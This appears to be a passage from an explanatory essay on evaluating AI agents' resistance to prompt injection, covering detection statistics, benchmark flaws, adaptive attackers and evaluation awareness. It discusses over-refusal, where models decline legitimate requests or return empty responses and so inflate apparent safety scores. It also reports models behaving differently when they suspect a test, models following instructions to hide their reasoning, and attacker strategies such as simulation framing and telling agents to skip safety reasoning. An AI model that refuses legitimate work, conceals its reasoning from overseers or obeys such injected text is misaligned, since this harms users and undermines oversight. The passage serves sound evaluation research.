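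Testers should also vary position and wording independently. If a benchmark puts plain requests in the middle of documents and emphatic commands at the end, a difference in success could come from either position or wording. With four positions and five kinds of wording, testers should run all 20 combinations. The perception runs then show in which positions the model misses the instruction, and the attack runs show which wordings it follows once it has read them. Each kind of wording also needs several paraphrases, as in *The Framing Gap*.

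### Discrimination and response bias

The test includes legitimate requests because a model can lower its attack success rate just by declining more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory separates *response bias*, which is how readily a model declines requests in general, from *discriminability*, which is how well it distinguishes the requests it should decline from those it should act on.

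Let H be the share of unauthorised requests that a model declines, and F the share of legitimate requests that it declines. The function z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) ≈ 1.96. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to decline.

Two assistants that each decline 96% of unauthorised requests have the same attack success rate, 4%, even if they treat legitimate requests very differently. If the first declines 5% of legitimate requests, it has d′ = 3.4 and c = −0.05. If the second declines 60% of them, it has d′ = 1.5 and c = −1.0. The second is far worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, and it matches the first's attack success rate by declining most legitimate requests.

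Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures to study how models refuse unsafe requests. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, which set priorities such as answering directly, asking for clarification or refusing. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a rule for doubtful cases.

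The models differed greatly in how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones (d′), but changing the system prompt mostly changed how readily they refused (c, where a lower value means readier refusal). All 13 refused more readily under prompts that prioritised refusal than under prompts that prioritised answering. As the prompts became more explicit, average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while average d′ hardly moved (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). At those averages, a model's refusals would rise from about 75% to 80% of unsafe requests and from about 4.6% to 5.8% of safe ones. A benchmark with only unsafe requests would show this as a gain in safety and miss the additional refusals of safe requests.

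If injections work the same way, a system prompt line warning an agent about instructions in documents might lower its attack success rate mainly by making it decline more of those instructions, including legitimate ones. This is an extrapolation, because users made the requests directly in the refusal analysis. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three strongest models on only 28 to 30 requests each, and a human rater agreed with their automated labels on 69% of a sample of responses.

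Edelman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 was about equally likely to do a task whether the request came from its user or a tool result, so its d′ was about zero. It could still do well on an ordinary injection benchmark built from those tasks, because it declined about 70% of them regardless of the source. The injections imitated message boundaries, so this result doesn't describe how well the model distinguishes the two sources in general.

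Two models can also get nearly the same score while behaving differently. The security company Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores on its tests. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, while Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time and usually explained what it was refusing and why. An empty response doesn't show whether the model recognised the injection, and it leaves the user without a finished task or a warning.

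These measures also can't distinguish poor perception from a strong bias towards declining, because a model that overlooks embedded requests acts on neither the unauthorised nor the legitimate ones. Calculating d′ and c only for requests the model can find when asked reduces this problem.

### Duplicated attacks

A benchmark of 1,000 attacks may contain far fewer than 1,000 distinct ideas. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates by comparing hashes of each attack's text, but this method misses copies that differ by even one character. When they grouped successful attacks by similarity of meaning, the largest group held 63 nearly identical texts, all from one participant. These texts presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, and they succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

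Suppose a test uses 1,000 attacks, made from 50 templates with 20 variants each, and 4% succeed. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points. If all the variants of a template succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 50 observations, and the margin is about 5.4 points. Real attacks will fall in between. Attackers reuse templates, so testers can keep the variants, but they should calculate the uncertainty over templates and scenarios instead of individual texts.

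Scores also depend on which models the attacks originally defeated. In the competition, the 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark collected mostly from weak models will make strong ones look safer than they are. Rankings can also change. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the live competition, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier had higher rates than it did on the fixed collection.

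Attacks in such a collection have also usually worked at least once by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Testing each attack once per model therefore gives a noisy result, and choosing attacks because they succeeded once makes the original success rate look higher than it would be on a repeat.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed set of attacks lets testers compare models, but developers can train against similar attacks. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A model could score well on familiar attacks because it has memorised them, in which case it should fail against a new phrasing.

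An adaptive attacker revises its attempts after seeing how they fail. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to do this, and uses it to train and test its production models. GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% may therefore partly reflect training against this particular attacker. Gray Swan's outside attacks succeeded against the model 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, although the two figures also differ in the number of attempts. One remedy is to test with an attacker that was never used in training. OpenAI did something similar in its fixed tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden help, by keeping half of the prompts out of training.

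An attacker described as "adaptive" may have adapted to models other than the one being tested. The version of Shade that Anthropic used on coding tasks had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. It could exploit weaknesses that Claude Opus 5 shared with those models, but it had not practised on any that were new.

Anthropic's browser test shows how much a fixed benchmark can miss. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic kept only environments in which the agent always viewed the attack. Without added safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the two models had scored almost the same, at 2.0% and 2.6% within 15 attempts. The tests differ in their attacks, tasks and software, so it isn't clear which difference explains Mythos 5's higher rate in the browser test. Because the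 agent always viewed the attack, a low score can't be explained by the agent never reaching the text, but an agent can view a page without perceiving an instruction on it.

Adaptive attackers also change what the success rate measures. They make the next instruction plainer when they see the model overlook one, and less suspicious when they see it refuse. With enough attempts, few attacks should fail because the model didn't notice them, so the success rate should move closer to the conditional compliance rate.

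### Suspicion of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in real use, which would inflate its score. OpenAI looked for signs of this in the reasoning traces of models repeating coding tasks from its own staff. GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 2.56% of runs, GPT-6 Sol in 4.76% and GPT-6 Astra in 8.83%. The rate in the original work sessions was 0.75%.

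GPT-6 Sol had 36% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks. When OpenAI kept only the tasks on which none of the three models had voiced suspicion, the reduction was 37%. So voiced suspicion doesn't seem to explain the improvement, at least for ordinary misbehaviour in coding.

Leaving out runs in which the model says it suspects a test would be riskier when measuring resistance to injections. An unexpected command in a supplier's email is a good reason to suspect a test, so a model that voices this suspicion has often perceived the injection. Excluding those runs would discard many of the cases in which the model perceived the injection best. Testers could instead compare how often the model voices suspicion in attack runs and in runs with harmless or legitimate requests. The artificial setting is probably the cause if the model does so equally often in all of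 them, while the injection is probably the cause if it does so mainly in the attack runs.

Models may also suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 voiced this suspicion less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and doesn't know why. Anthropic also analyzed the model's internal activations and found cases in which Opus 5 represented that something might be grading it but didn't mention this.

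### Reasoning traces as evidence

Reasoning traces are also becoming less useful as evidence of perception. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form or content of their own reasoning, such as an instruction to think about something unrelated while solving a problem. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, GPT-6 Sol 23.2% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. When Astra was told to recall which official had a certain nickname without reasoning about the question, it filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a desk and then answered correctly.

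This shows that a model can solve a problem without visible reasoning about it when someone tells it to, and not that it hides its reasoning unprompted. But an attacker can tell it to. In the competition, participants often told agents to suppress their doubts or skip their safety reasoning, and this was among the more successful strategies. (Most of the models had reasoning switched off, so the competition doesn't show what such commands do to a trace.)

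If fewer of the instructions that models perceive appear in their traces, tests that rely on traces will underestimate perception and overestimate compliance. Suppose model B still perceives 950 instructions and follows 38, but only 500 appear in its trace, including all 38 that it follows. A tester who relied on the trace would calculate a conditional compliance rate of 7.6% instead of 4%, and might conclude that B had become less perceptive and more obedient. Kariyappa and Suh's three-stage diagnosis also relies on traces and has a similar problem.

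### Whether a defender needs more than the overall rate

If the agent and the mix of attacks stay the same, a company that uses the agent needs to know only the overall rate at which attacks succeed. When an attack fails, the company's files are safe whether the agent refused, missed the instruction, or tried to follow it and failed. The expected number of successful attacks is the overall rate times the number of attempts, and knowing the three factors separately doesn't improve that estimate.

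The overall rate is also the right measure for a complete product, which may stop an attack after the model has given way. Anthropic's strongest browser safeguards inspect incoming text and block dangerous actions. With them switched on, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, whereas 11 scenarios had at least one success without them. (With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true share of similar scenarios that such attacks would break could still be as high as about 2.3%.)

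But companies replace their models, connect new tools and give agents longer documents, and any of these changes can raise perception or execution. In the example, Model A's overall rate rose from 4.0% to 9.5% though the attacks didn't change. A company could have predicted this rise fairly well from A's conditional compliance rate, but would have had no reason to expect it from the overall rate alone.

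Attackers also adjust to what a model overlooks. Once they learn that A misses requests in footnotes, they will put them in the first line. If both models perceived every instruction, and their rates of following the instructions they perceive stayed the same, A's attack success rate would be 10% and B's 4%.

A model that perceives an attack and declines it can also warn the company using it. Of the 1,000 instructions, B perceived but did not follow 912, and A only 360. The company could use B's warnings to block the sender or protect its other agents, but A could not warn the company about the 600 instructions that A missed.
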